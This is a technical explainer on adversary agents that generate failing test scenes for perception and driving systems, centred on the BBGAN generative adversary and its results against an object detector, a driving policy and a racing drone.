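# Adversary agents that search for failures in perception and driving systems

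## Testing an agent by training an adversary against it

An adversary agent is a program that learns to make another program, the agent under test, fail. In perception and driving, the agent under test has already been trained. It may be a detector that finds objects in camera images, a perception system that uses laser scans, or a policy that drives a car. The adversary changes the conditions the agent meets, such as the camera angle, the weather or the behaviour of a nearby vehicle, and earns a reward when the agent does badly. Most of these tests run in simulation, where crashes are harmless. Engineers use them to find weaknesses before a system reaches the road and, with additional statistics, to estimate how often it will fail there.

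The method combines two lines of research. Work on image recognition showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network mislabel it. Separately, engineers of aircraft and control systems built software that searches simulations for violations of a safety rule, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) formulates the game between adversary and agent generally enough to cover pixel changes, object detectors and driving policies.

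### Detectors, driving policies and simulators

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. For each object, it gives a bounding box, which is four numbers that place a rectangle around the object, and a probability for each class it can recognize. For a truck, these probabilities might include 0.90 for "truck" and 0.06 for "bus". The probability of a class is the detector's confidence in it. A detector can fail by missing an object, giving it the wrong class or putting the box in the wrong place.

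*DriveZero* (2026) defines an end-to-end driving policy as one system that maps onboard observations and navigation intent directly to vehicle motion. The policy that Hamdi and colleagues tested takes a camera image and a command such as "turn right at the next intersection" and returns the car's controls. Unlike a detector's output, the policy's output affects its next input, so a slight steering error changes the next image and, in turn, the next steering command. A simulation that reproduces this dependence is called closed-loop.

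The simulator builds a scene from a short list of numbers, called scene parameters, and produces images of it. Each parameter has a physical meaning. For the detector, Hamdi and colleagues used the 3D graphics program Blender and eight parameters, including the camera's distance and the angles of the camera and lamp. For the driving policy, they used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and three parameters: the height of the camera on the car, the camera's pitch, and the weather. Every parameter has a lower and an upper limit, so the possible tests are the points in a box with one dimension per parameter.

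### One round of the search

The game repeats the same few steps, often thousands of times:

1. The adversary proposes a value for every scene parameter.
2. The simulator builds the scene and sends the agent an observation, usually an image.
3. The agent acts. The simulator updates the scene, records a reward for the agent and sends the next observation, until the episode ends.
4. The adversary receives the episode score Q, the sum of the agent's rewards.
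5. The adversary updates itself so that its next proposals will bring the score down.

A test counts as a failure when Q is at or below a failure threshold, ε (epsilon). The tester chooses both Q and ε, and these choices determine what the search can find. For the detector, an episode is a single step with one image and one answer. Hamdi and colleagues set Q to the detector's highest confidence in the correct class and ε to 0.3, so a car detected with a confidence of 0.25 counts as missed. Their formula has no term for the position of the box, so a correct label on a badly placed box would pass. For the driving policy, they scored each route 1 if the car reached its destination and 0 otherwise. Q was the average score over five pairs of start and end points, and ε was 0.6, so a camera position or weather setting counted as a failure if the car failed on at least two of the five routes.

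CARLA's public leaderboard uses a finer score, which *AD²* (2026) describes as the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. If each collision multiplied the score by 0.6, a car that completed 90 percent of its route and collided twice would receive 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.32. An infraction that does not stop the car from arriving lowers this score but may not change one that only records whether the car arrived.

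Graded scores also make the search easier. When failures are rare, a score of only "crash" or "no crash" comes out the same in test after test, so the adversary has nothing to learn from. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) report in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the usual remedy in driving is to use the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles during the episode. A gap of one metre then counts as progress over a gap of five.

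The adversary receives the score but no information about the agent's inner workings. In this "black box" setting, the tester can run the system and score it but does not use its weights or gradients, even if they are available. As Corso and colleagues point out, a system also counts as a black box when its internals are too complex to reason about, and a neural network with millions of parameters is generally too large for the mathematical tools that can prove properties of small ones. A black-box search can find failures, but it cannot establish that none exist, as a proof can. If it finds none, it can only raise confidence as the number of tests grows.

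The agent under test stays frozen while the adversary learns, so every failure the adversary finds applies to one fixed version of the software. In adversarial training, both learn. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) sets up a zero-sum game in which the adversary adjusts the surrounding traffic to lower the driving policy's expected reward, the policy then trains against that traffic to raise it, and the two phases alternate. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) applies the same alternation to a simulated left turn at an intersection. Such training is meant to produce a better driver, whereas a test evaluates the existing one. If the driver kept changing during the test, a failure found early in the search might no longer occur by the end. For the same reason, test results can't be relied on after engineers retrain the agent, since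 old weaknesses may have gone and new ones may have appeared.

### Why average accuracy hides rare failures

Researchers usually evaluate a perception system by running it on a fixed set of labelled images and reporting the share it gets right. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how this score can hide a serious failure. A test set for a driving system has one million images of ordinary road, where the car should keep going, and one image with a baby in front of the car, where it should stop at once. A system that always keeps going is right on all but one image, an accuracy of 99.9999 percent. A system that stops for the baby but brakes needlessly on two of the ordinary images scores lower.

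The evaluation in the example has two faults. The average gives every image equal weight, although some mistakes do far more harm than others. The test set also contains only the images that somebody thought to collect, so without the one picture of the baby, the always-driving system would have scored 100 percent.

More data helps with the second fault only up to a point. An image depends on the object's position, rotation and material, the strength and direction of the light, and the camera's position, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly. In one version of their test, Shu and colleagues gave the search nine factors with 100 possible values each, which makes 10¹⁸ combinations for a single object. Random tests can miss failures altogether when there are so many combinations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that reliably producing even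 one failure by random testing can take more resources than the agent's entire training.

A fixed test is also limited because different agents fail in different places. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested several driving policies against an adversary that controls other traffic. A planner with rigid lane-keeping rules suffered mainly side impacts. A simpler policy, which mostly regulates its distance to the car ahead, crashed about equally often at the front, side and rear, so no single list of hard cases would have served both. Shu and colleagues compare the fixed test to a standardised exam and the adversary to an interviewer, who can begin with general questions and then focus on the subject where the candidate seems weak.

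### Scene parameters and pixels

A search over scene parameters is easily confused with the pixel attack, the best-known attack on neural networks. A pixel attack starts with one image that the network classifies correctly and adds a small amount of noise, chosen to make the network misclassify the result. The search for this noise naturally starts at zero and stays close to it, so a successful attack shows only that the network fails on some image near the original.

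A scene search has no such starting point, since no camera angle is the original one. Shu and colleagues explain that the search must begin with the entire range of every parameter, and that successive tests can use very different values. Such a search can reveal that a detector fails across a whole band of viewing angles, and this finding does not depend on any particular picture.

In Hamdi and colleagues' framework, the pixel attack is a special case in which the parameters are the noise values. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 of these values, whereas the detector tests use eight parameters. An engineer can read a list of eight physical quantities and look for the cause of a failure in the camera mounting or the training data, which isn't possible with a pattern of noise values. Hamdi and colleagues add that changes of viewpoint and lighting are more likely to arise naturally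 than finely tuned noise.

Both methods need some assurance that the correct answer has stayed the same. The pixel attack keeps the noise small. The scene search limits its parameters to ranges in which, as Shu and colleagues require, a person would still recognise the object. If those ranges allowed total darkness, the adversary could produce a failure that no camera-based detector could avoid. The search would also miss every failure caused by low sun if the ranges excluded it.

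### What the adversary controls

The adversary can act on a test in three ways. It can set the scene before the episode starts, as in the game described so far. It can disturb the episode as it runs, for example by adding noise to a sensor at every time step. Or it can control other road users, making them brake in front of the ego vehicle (the one the agent drives) or cut into its lane. In an introduction to the subject, Stanford AI Lab uses the term "disturbances" for sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and environmental conditions.

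An adversary that acts during the episode has far more power and a far larger space to search. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway with one adversary vehicle. At each of up to 40 steps, that vehicle can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. From a single starting position, there are 5⁴⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 9 × 10²⁷.

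The adversary's starting position also affects how many failures it finds. After training the adversary vehicle, Humeniuk and colleagues replayed its successful manoeuvres from other lanes, gaps and speeds, and the controller under test responded anew each time. Training and replay together found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. A collision counted as valid only if the adversary had left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Without this restriction, the count could include unavoidable crashes, such as when the adversary swerves into the controller's lane a metre ahead.

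### What the search is for

The simplest goal is to find a single failure. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the system always obeys its safety rule. Falsification is too easy for software that drives in cities. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Corso remarks that some pathological situation will always cause a crash. His survey therefore adds the stricter task of finding the most likely failure, given a model of how often each disturbance occurs. Seven of the nine tools in the survey offered only falsification.

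A more ambitious goal is a failure distribution, from which the tester can draw new failing tests at will. Hamdi and colleagues pursue it with a generative network, which learns to produce samples resembling a given set. Their definition includes every parameter setting with Q at or below ε but doesn't specify how often each should occur. They drew their candidate settings evenly from the permitted ranges, so a condition that is rare on real roads gets as much weight as one that occurs daily. Corso and colleagues instead describe a failure distribution that weights each failure by its likelihood in the real environment.

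The remaining goal is to estimate the failure probability, the chance that the agent fails when conditions are sampled as often as they occur in reality. The adversary's success rate does not measure this. Suppose that a detector fails only when the sun is low and the road is wet, and that these conditions fill 5 percent of the box of scene parameters but only 0.1 percent of driving time. The detector will then fail 5 percent of random tests spread evenly over the box. An adversary that has learned the weak region will have a fooling rate (the share of its proposed tests in which the agent fails) close to 100 percent, even if it suffers from mode collapse and proposes nearly the same scene every time. The failure probability on the road is still 0.1 percent.

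### Relation to other black-box searches

Corso and colleagues sort the existing methods into four families, according to the information they use and the task they are used for. Black-box optimisation treats a complete test as one point and looks for the point with the worst score. The simulator only has to return a number at the end, but for tests that unfold over time, the search space grows exponentially with their length. Path planning builds a failure step by step, branching out from states the simulator has already reached. It can reuse partial runs if the simulator can return to an intermediate state, but it works poorly with randomness. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks the next disturbance from the current state. It handles randomness and long episodes well, but it needs many simulations and its training can be brittle. Importance sampling is used to estimate failure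 probabilities. It tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reweights the results to match the true frequencies.

The boundaries between these families of methods are loose. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to the scores seen so far and use its predictions to choose the next test. This is a form of optimisation, but they use it to estimate the probability of failure. The generative adversary of Hamdi and colleagues also falls between families. It needs only the score at the end of each episode, like an optimiser, and produces a distribution to sample from, like importance sampling, though that distribution doesn't reflect real-world frequencies.

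All of these methods run the system on selected cases, and they are only part of validation. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and failure probability estimation along with formal methods for reachability analysis, which compute the states a system can enter, and runtime monitoring, which tracks the system's behavior during operation.

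## How a generative network learns a distribution of failures

A random search gives an engineer a list of failing tests. To get more, the engineer must search again or find a way to generate them. Hamdi and colleagues' adversary, the black-box generative adversarial network (BBGAN), is a neural network trained to do the latter. It takes random numbers as input and returns a complete list of scene parameters. After training, each new set of random numbers should produce a scene in which the agent fails. The network learns from failures that random tests have already found, so the scenes it generates depend heavily on which of those failures Hamdi and colleagues include in its training data.

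### What the fooling distribution leaves open

The network's target is what Hamdi and colleagues call the fooling distribution, P. If μ stands for a list of scene parameters, A for the agent and E_μ for the environment that the simulator builds from μ, the definition reads:

μ ∼ P ⇔ Q(A, E_μ) ≤ ε, with every parameter between its limits

The formula determines which settings are failures but not the probability of each. Suppose a detector misses trucks seen from directly above and trucks lit from behind. A distribution that gives each kind of scene half the probability satisfies the formula, and so does one that gives the overhead views 99.9 percent.

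Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, close this gap by weighting each failure according to its real-world likelihood, as Corso and colleagues do. They assign zero probability to every disturbance that the system survives and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The strict goal that Hamdi and colleagues set for the adversary is to bring the agent's average score as low as possible while its proposals cover all the failing settings and no others. They then relax the second condition, so that the proposals only have to lie within the failing set. Mode collapse can solve this relaxed problem perfectly, because an adversary that always proposes the single worst scene meets the relaxed condition and achieves the lowest possible average. The relaxed goal doesn't require variety, so any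 variety in the proposals has to come from the way the network trains.

### Generators and discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The generator, G, turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an output that should resemble a set of real examples. The discriminator, D, takes a real or generated example and estimates the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

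Most early GANs produced images. In BBGAN, the examples are lists of scene parameters, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, and both networks are small, with two layers each. They train on this loss:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(μ)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over the real examples in the first term and over random vectors z from a normal distribution in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the total and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator affects only the second term. If the discriminator gives 0.9 to every real example and 0.1 to every generated one, the total is 2 × log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than giving 0.5 to every example, the total falls to 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39.

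Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator makes one or more updates on a batch of real and generated examples. The generator then produces a new batch and makes one update, using the gradient passed back through the discriminator. This gradient gives the direction to change each generated number so that the discriminator rates the example as more likely to be real. Early in training, the discriminator rejects nearly every generated example with high confidence, so the second term hardly changes when the generator improves a little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which leads to the same end point but gives much stronger gradients at the start.

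For a given generator, the best possible discriminator returns, at any point μ, the density of real examples divided by the sum of the real and generated densities. Where real examples are three times as dense as generated ones, it returns 0.75, and the generator can improve by producing more samples there. This advantage disappears only when the two densities are equal everywhere and the discriminator returns 0.5 throughout. A GAN that reaches this point reproduces the distribution of its real examples, including the probability of each.

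### Selecting the worst hundred tests

For BBGAN, the real examples would have to be draws from the fooling distribution, which nobody has. Hamdi and colleagues supply a substitute through a step they call the inducer. The full procedure is short:

1. Draw N lists of scene parameters at random, evenly from the permitted ranges.
2. Run the agent on each list and record its score Q.
3. Sort the lists by Q, lowest first.
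4. Keep the s lowest, provided that they count as failures. These form the "induced set".
5. Train the generator and discriminator with the induced set as the real examples.
6. Drop the discriminator and use the generator as the adversary.

For the detector, Hamdi and colleagues set N to 20,000 images for each of 12 object classes, or 240,000 in all. Each test of the driving policy took 15 minutes, so they limited N to 1,000 for each driving task, or 250 hours of simulation if the tests run one after another. The induced set always had 100 members.

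All of these tests run before the generator's first update, and the training that follows needs no simulator. This saves a great deal of time, but the generator's proposals are not tested on the agent during training. The discriminator only compares them with the 100 known failures. A proposal can closely resemble those failures yet describe a scene that the agent handles well, and the loss would not penalise it.

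Chance also affects which tests reach the induced set. For each image, Hamdi and colleagues picked a 3D model at random from the class, and the model is not one of the eight parameters. The detector may miss one aeroplane from a given camera angle but detect another. Keeping the 100 lowest scores out of 20,000 single images therefore favours settings that happened to be paired with a difficult model. This may partly explain why only 13.2 percent of the generator's aeroplane scenes fooled the detector in fresh tests, although all 100 scenes it had learned from were failures. A generator that fitted its training set badly would produce the same result. Retesting each of the 100 scenes with several other aeroplanes would separate the two explanations.

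### How the score reaches the generator

BBGAN uses the adversary's reward only to rank the tests. The inducer uses this ranking to select the induced set, and the two networks receive the selected scenes' parameters without their scores. Scenes with scores of 0.001 and 0.02 count equally if both are in the induced set, while a scene ranked 101st falls outside it and is not used. Any other scoring that kept the tests in the same order, such as squaring every score, would produce the same induced set.

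Hamdi and colleagues train the generator with the discriminator's gradient, which is always available because the discriminator is a neural network that they train themselves. They cannot use the obvious choice, the gradient of Q with respect to the scene parameters, because they treat both the simulator and the agent as black boxes.

A policy-gradient adversary, which is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, uses the size of the reward directly. It keeps an explicit probability distribution over its proposals, p_θ, with adjustable weights θ. After each test, it changes the weights by an amount proportional to

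(b − Q) × ∇_θ log p_θ(μ)

where b is a reference value such as the average score so far. The second factor is the direction in which μ becomes more probable. With b at 0.5, a test that scores 0.05 raises the probability of its scene nine times as strongly as one that scores 0.45, and a test that scores 0.9 lowers it. A generator trained as a GAN can't use this rule as it stands, since it produces samples without computing their probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of their method.

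A policy gradient also suits an adversary that acts during the episode, whereas BBGAN sets its parameters only at the start. Delecki and colleagues used a policy-gradient adversary as a baseline in their tests of simulated robots and vehicles. They note that such adversaries tend to settle on a single type of failure, because the reward keeps favouring whatever has worked best. BBGAN's training partly protects against this, because a discriminator can learn to recognise a generator that keeps repeating one of the 100 examples. However, nothing in the selection of those examples prevents them from all being the same type of failure.

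### Boosting

Hamdi and colleagues improve the first generator by training a second one on a better pool of tests. The first generator's proposals fail more often than random ones do, so adding them to the pool is a cheap way to obtain more bad scores. The procedure, which they call boosting, can run for several stages. If Ω₀ is the original pool of N random tests and G₀ the first generator, the update rule is:

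Ω_k = Ω_{k−1} ∪ {βN samples from G_{k−1}}

At each stage, the agent runs on the new samples, the inducer sorts the enlarged pool and keeps the worst 100, and a new GAN trains on them. The boosting rate β determines how many samples the previous generator contributes. Hamdi and colleagues set it to 0.5, because adding only a few samples would barely change the induced set. Boosting here is named after AdaBoost, which trains a series of classifiers, each focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. BBGAN keeps only the last generator, whereas AdaBoost combines all its classifiers.

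A rate of 0.5 requires 10,000 more images per object class, or 500 more driving tests, which take 125 hours at 15 minutes each. Hamdi and colleagues therefore ran only 10 percent and entered every result five times to make up the total. The description implies that the copies are sorted as separate entries. If so, when the new samples score worse than everything else in the pool, the 100 places in the induced set go to five copies each of only 20 scenes.

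The rule also adds no new random tests after the first stage. If the original pool contained no example of a kind of failure, a later generator can discover it only by accident, because training pushes the generator towards the failures already found.

To justify boosting, Hamdi and colleagues argue that each stage lowers the agent's average score on the generator's proposals or leaves it unchanged. The enlarged pool contains the βN samples from the previous generator, so the βN lowest scores in the pool can't have a higher average than those samples. The proof assumes that the induced set has exactly βN members, which would be 10,000 for the detector, but the detector's set has only 100. The argument still holds because the average of the lowest 100 scores is never above the average of the lowest 10,000.

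The proof is weaker in the step from the induced set to the generator. It assumes that the new generator's proposals score as low, on average, as the examples it learned from, which a GAN doesn't guarantee. In the detector tests, boosting raised the average fooling rate from 74.5 to 80.5 percent, but the rate for cars fell from 81.6 to 67.4 percent. Although a fooling rate is not an average score, a drop this large suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold. Even when it does, a lower average score doesn't show that the generator covers more kinds of failure, because the generator could lower the average by proposing examples only from the worst failing region.

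The cycle of sampling, keeping the worst results and refitting is older than BBGAN. Delecki and colleagues describe it as the cross-entropy method, which refits a simple distribution such as a mixture of bell curves. A GAN can represent more complicated distributions, but it doesn't provide the probability of each sample, which importance sampling requires.

### The convergence argument

Hamdi and colleagues support BBGAN with an argument that it learns the whole fooling distribution in the limit of endless data. They define a function

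f(μ) = max(0, Q − ε)

which is zero for every failing setting and positive for every other. All failures are then equally good minima of f. A theorem from a textbook on optimisation by Audet and Hare states that a search through an ever denser set of points reaches a global minimum if it never stops. Hamdi and colleagues conclude that, as N grows without limit, the induced set comes to include every failing setting. A GAN trained on that set then learns its distribution, by a theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues.

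The theorem on search, as Hamdi and colleagues state it, concerns only the best point found so far, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will find every minimum. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, proved a similar result for random search, and their proof shows how to fix this gap. It requires that the random draws eventually hit every region of positive volume. Draws spread evenly over the box of scene parameters meet this requirement, so every failing region with some volume will eventually supply examples. The search can miss only isolated points. Solis and Wets give the example of a function that equals x² everywhere except at x = 1, where it drops to −10. A random search finds that value only if it happens to test exactly x = 1. This exception hardly matters for camera angles and lighting, since a failure confined to a single exact angle would almost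 never occur.

The same paper contains a formula for how long the search takes. If a failing region fills a fraction m of the box, the probability that k random tests all miss it is (1 − m)^k. For a region that fills 0.1 percent of the box, the detector's pool of 20,000 tests would miss it about two times in a billion, but the driving policy's pool of 1,000 would miss it 37 percent of the time. Solis and Wets point out that the tester seldom knows m in advance.

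The more serious difficulty is that the argument requires an induced set that grows to include every failure, while the experiments always keep 100 tests from the pool. The function f also treats all failures as equal, whereas the inducer sorts them by Q and keeps the most extreme. With s fixed, a larger pool therefore worsens coverage. The worst 100 tests are the lowest 0.5 percent of a pool of 20,000, but would be the lowest 0.005 percent of a pool of two million. As N grew further, the induced set would narrow towards the scenes with the lowest scores.

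Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of examples needed depends on the number of scene parameters, yet they use 100 examples whether there are three parameters or eight. Splitting each parameter's range in half divides a three-parameter space into 8 cells and an eight-parameter space into 256, so 100 examples can't reach every cell in the larger space.

The final step relies on Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem about GANs, which requires that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reach its optimum after every change to the generator, and that each update improve the generated distribution itself. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights instead, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the loss is nonconvex in the generator's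 weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the usual conditions for global convergence do not hold.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) showed in theory that training can appear successful while the generated distribution remains far from its target. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) estimated how many different faces a GAN could produce by looking for near-duplicates in batches of its pictures. The method uses the same reasoning that makes a shared birthday likely in a group of only 23 people. For one well-known GAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half of the time, which suggests that the network could produce only about 160,000 (400²) different faces, fewer than its training set contained. In their tests, the variety grew with the size of the discriminator. Their numbers are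 for images and don't carry over to lists of eight parameters, but BBGAN's discriminator is very small, so its variety may also be limited.

The theorem also implies that a GAN that perfectly matched the distribution of its 100 training examples would reproduce only those 100 scenes. The generator can propose new failures only because training stops short of that optimum. Hamdi and colleagues compared four generated scenes with their nearest neighbours in the training set and found distances of 0.56 to 0.81, in a space where each parameter runs from −1 to 1, so the generator had not simply memorised its examples. Arora and Zhang's face generators also produced new faces, but the faces lacked variety.

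### How many failures the network learns from

The paper's results show how far the experiments are from the conditions of the proof. Hamdi and colleagues report the failure rate for each task on the "full set", presumably the whole pool of random tests. Multiplying this rate by N gives the number of failures available to the inducer, which keeps 100 of them.

| Task | Tests in the pool | Failure rate | Failures found | Share of failures kept |
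|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, average of 12 classes | 20,000 | 37.1% | about 7,400 | 1.3% |
| Driving in a straight line | 1,000 | 10.6% | 106 | 94% |
| Driving with one turn | 1,000 | 19.5% | 195 | 51% |
| Driving between two random points | 1,000 | 46.3% | 463 | 22% |

The detection figure is uncertain because Hamdi and colleagues never define the full set, and because a separate random sample of scenes gave a higher average failure rate, 45.7 percent. Two evenly drawn samples of the same box should agree closely. At the higher rate, the pool would hold about 9,100 failures per class, and the network would learn from 1.1 percent of them.

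By either figure, the detector's generator learns from a small, unrepresentative fraction of the known failures. Suppose the detector's confidence drops to 0.02 for trucks seen from above, which make up 5 percent of the box, and to 0.2 for trucks lit from behind, which make up another 10 percent. A pool of 20,000 images would contain about 1,000 failures of the first kind and 2,000 of the second. All 100 images in the induced set would be overhead views, so the generator would never receive an example of the more common failure, even though the tester had already found about 2,000 of them.

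The failure threshold does not affect this selection, because more than 100 tests in the pool failed in every task. Three tasks with a racing drone, for example, produced between 158 and 235 failures each. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would change the fooling rate that Hamdi and colleagues report but not the trained generator. In effect, BBGAN learns the fooling distribution for a stricter threshold, set by the score of the hundredth-worst test.

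Driving in a straight line comes much closer to the conditions of the proof, since the inducer discards only 6 of 106 failures. The remaining weakness is that the pool of 1,000 settings may contain no example of a small failing region. The harder driving tasks also have many tied scores, because each setting's score is the share of five routes that the car completed and can take only six values. Among 463 failures, the cutoff after the first 100 may fall within a group of tied settings, in which case their order in the list decides which ones the generator learns from.

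Keeping every failure would bring the method closer to the proof and require no extra simulation, because the agent has already run on all of them. Delecki and colleagues' later procedure nearly does this. It also sorts tests by score and retrains a generator on the worst, but its cut-off never drops below the failure threshold, so it never rejects a known failure for being too mild. Lowering the cut-off in stages also helps when failures are rare. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a simulated intersection where, in one scenario, only about 1.5 in a million random tests ended in a collision. At that rate, a pool of 20,000 tests would most likely contain no failures, leaving BBGAN's inducer with nothing to select.

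## The tests on an object detector, a driving policy and a racing drone

Hamdi and colleagues tested BBGAN on three trained agents: an object detector, a driving policy and a policy that flies a racing drone. They compared it with simpler methods of generating failures, from random draws to regression on the scores. The number of scene parameters differs between the tests, so the results show when a generative network improves on the simpler methods.

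### The detector

The detector is YOLOv3, which predicts every box and class in a single pass over the image, fast enough to run in real time. Hamdi and colleagues built an open urban scene in Blender with one object in the middle. They collected 100 3D shapes in 12 classes, from cars, buses and trucks to bottles and dining tables, and each image shows a random shape from the class under test. The camera circles the object, and both the camera and the single spotlight always point at the object's centre.

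The eight scene parameters are the camera's distance, two angles for the camera, two angles for the light and three values for the object's colour. The light's strength and distance and the object's semi-metallic surface stay the same. No scene puts the object at the edge of the picture, surrounds it with other objects or includes rain, so a missed detection must be due to the object's shape or colour, the viewpoint or the direction of the light.

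After training a method, Hamdi and colleagues used it to generate 250 new scenes per class, or 3,000 in all. They counted the scenes in which the detector's confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or less. With 250 scenes, a rate near 50 percent can vary by about six points in either direction by chance, so small differences within one class mean little.

### The driving policy

The driving policy learned by copying recordings of an expert, a method called imitation learning. It is "conditional" because it receives a command along with each image. It trained in several kinds of weather but always with the camera in the same position. Hamdi and colleagues varied the camera's height and pitch, which would also change if the policy were installed in a different vehicle, and picked the weather from settings such as "clear noon" and "cloudy after rain". The car had to drive in a straight line,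 complete one turn or navigate between two random points.

A setting counts as a failure when the car completes at most three of its five routes, so a camera position with which it completes three counts the same as one with which it completes none. Five routes are also a small sample. If the car had a 90 percent chance of completing each route, whatever the camera position and weather, it would still fail two or more of the five in about 8 percent of tests. The failure rate among random settings for driving in a straight line was not much higher, at 10.6 percent, so some of those failures may be due to chance rather than the camera. But chance can't explain a fooling rate near 100 percent, because settings that failed by chance would mostly pass when tested again. Running more routes per setting would have taken much longer, and the pools for the three driving tasks already needed about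 750 hours of simulation.

### The racing drone

For the third test, Hamdi and colleagues used Sim4CV, a simulator for computer vision research, to fly a simulated drone through a series of gates. A neural network turns the camera image into waypoints, and a conventional feedback controller steers the drone towards them. The gates are evenly spaced along a smooth curve. Three, four or five anchor points on a plane determine the curve's shape, and the adversary moves these points. Each point has two coordinates, so the tracks have six, eight or ten parameters if every coordinate can vary.

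The score is the share of gates that the drone passes. If it doesn't reach the next gate within 10 seconds, the simulator puts it back at the last gate it passed. A score of 0.7 or lower counts as a failure.

The adversary changes only the geometry of the course, so the drone may fail because it flies badly even if it sees every gate. The score also doesn't distinguish tracks that this drone flies badly from tracks that no drone could fly. Testing a second policy or a human pilot on the same tracks would have helped to tell them apart.

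### The simpler methods

Random sampling draws every parameter uniformly from its permitted range. Its fooling rate is the baseline for the search methods, since it measures how often the tested system fails without any search.

Hamdi and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures with 1, 10 and 50 components to the same 100 worst tests that BBGAN learns from, then drew new scenes from each mixture. A Gaussian is a bell curve in several dimensions, and a mixture adds several of them together to describe a more complicated distribution. These mixtures are the most direct comparison with BBGAN because they replace only its generative network. However, the 50-component mixture has too little data. In eight dimensions, each component has 44 adjustable numbers (8 for its centre and 36 for its widths and tilt), so 50 components have 2,200, while 100 examples with eight parameters each supply only 800.

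Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of earlier scores to pick each test. This version chooses the setting with the highest expected improvement:

E[max(0, Q_best − Q(μ))]

Q_best is the lowest score yet, and the formula gives the model's prediction of how far, on average, the next score will fall below it. Hamdi and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, took the worst tests from the last 1,000, fitted Gaussian mixtures to them and reported the best mixture. They used this method only on the detector. Each step depends on the one before, so the tests must run one at a time, and 10,000 driving tests of 15 minutes would take more than 100 days. BBGAN's random tests are independent, so they can run on many computers at once.

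The remaining two methods predict the score from the scene parameters. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates groups of points with boundaries that leave the widest possible margin on either side. Hamdi and colleagues divided the range of scores into five equal bins and trained the classifier to predict the bin for each setting. Gaussian process regression predicts the score itself, in effect as an average of known scores weighted towards nearby tests. For both methods, the researchers drew random settings and kept the ones with the lowest predicted scores. Both methods learn from the entire pool, including the tests the agent passed, so they have far more data than BBGAN.

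### Fooling rates

The table gives the fooling rates in percent. For the Gaussian mixtures, it shows the version with 10 components.

| Method | Detection, 12 classes | Straight line | One turn | Navigation | 3-anchor track | 4-anchor track | 5-anchor track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45.7 | 8 | 18 | 48 | 22 | 30 | 16 |
| Gaussian mixture | 49.0 | 90 | 72 | 98 | 57 | 63 | 33 |
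| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Support vector machine | 45.8 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 30 | 14 |
| Gaussian process regression | 45.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 94 | 44 |
| BBGAN | 74.5 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 42 | 94 | 86 |
| BBGAN, boosted | 80.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 98 | 92 |

In the object detection test, boosted BBGAN fooled YOLOv3 in 80.5 percent of scenes, compared with 56.1 percent for Bayesian optimisation and about 46 percent for random sampling. It beat every simpler method in each of the 12 classes, with rates ranging from 33 percent for aeroplanes to 100 percent for buses, chairs and trucks. Boosting raised the rate in seven classes, most for motorbikes (from 45.2 to 82 percent), and lowered it in the other five.

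The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is not quite even, because that method ran 10,000 tests, whereas BBGAN began with a pool of 20,000 and ran more for boosting. The two regression methods had the full pool and still did no better than random sampling. For benches, Gaussian process regression chose scenes that fooled the detector only 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent for random scenes. A method that selects the scenes with the lowest predicted scores should not do worse than random sampling, so the regression probably fitted the data badly. A better-tuned regression might have narrowed the gap, since the parameters do contain the necessary information: BBGAN reached 91.6 percent on the same class before boosting.

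In the driving tests, the choice of method hardly matters. BBGAN and both regression methods reached 96 to 100 percent on every task, and Hamdi and colleagues note that some of the simpler methods do well with only three parameters. Among the methods that learn, only the single Gaussian did clearly worse, at 30 to 64 percent.

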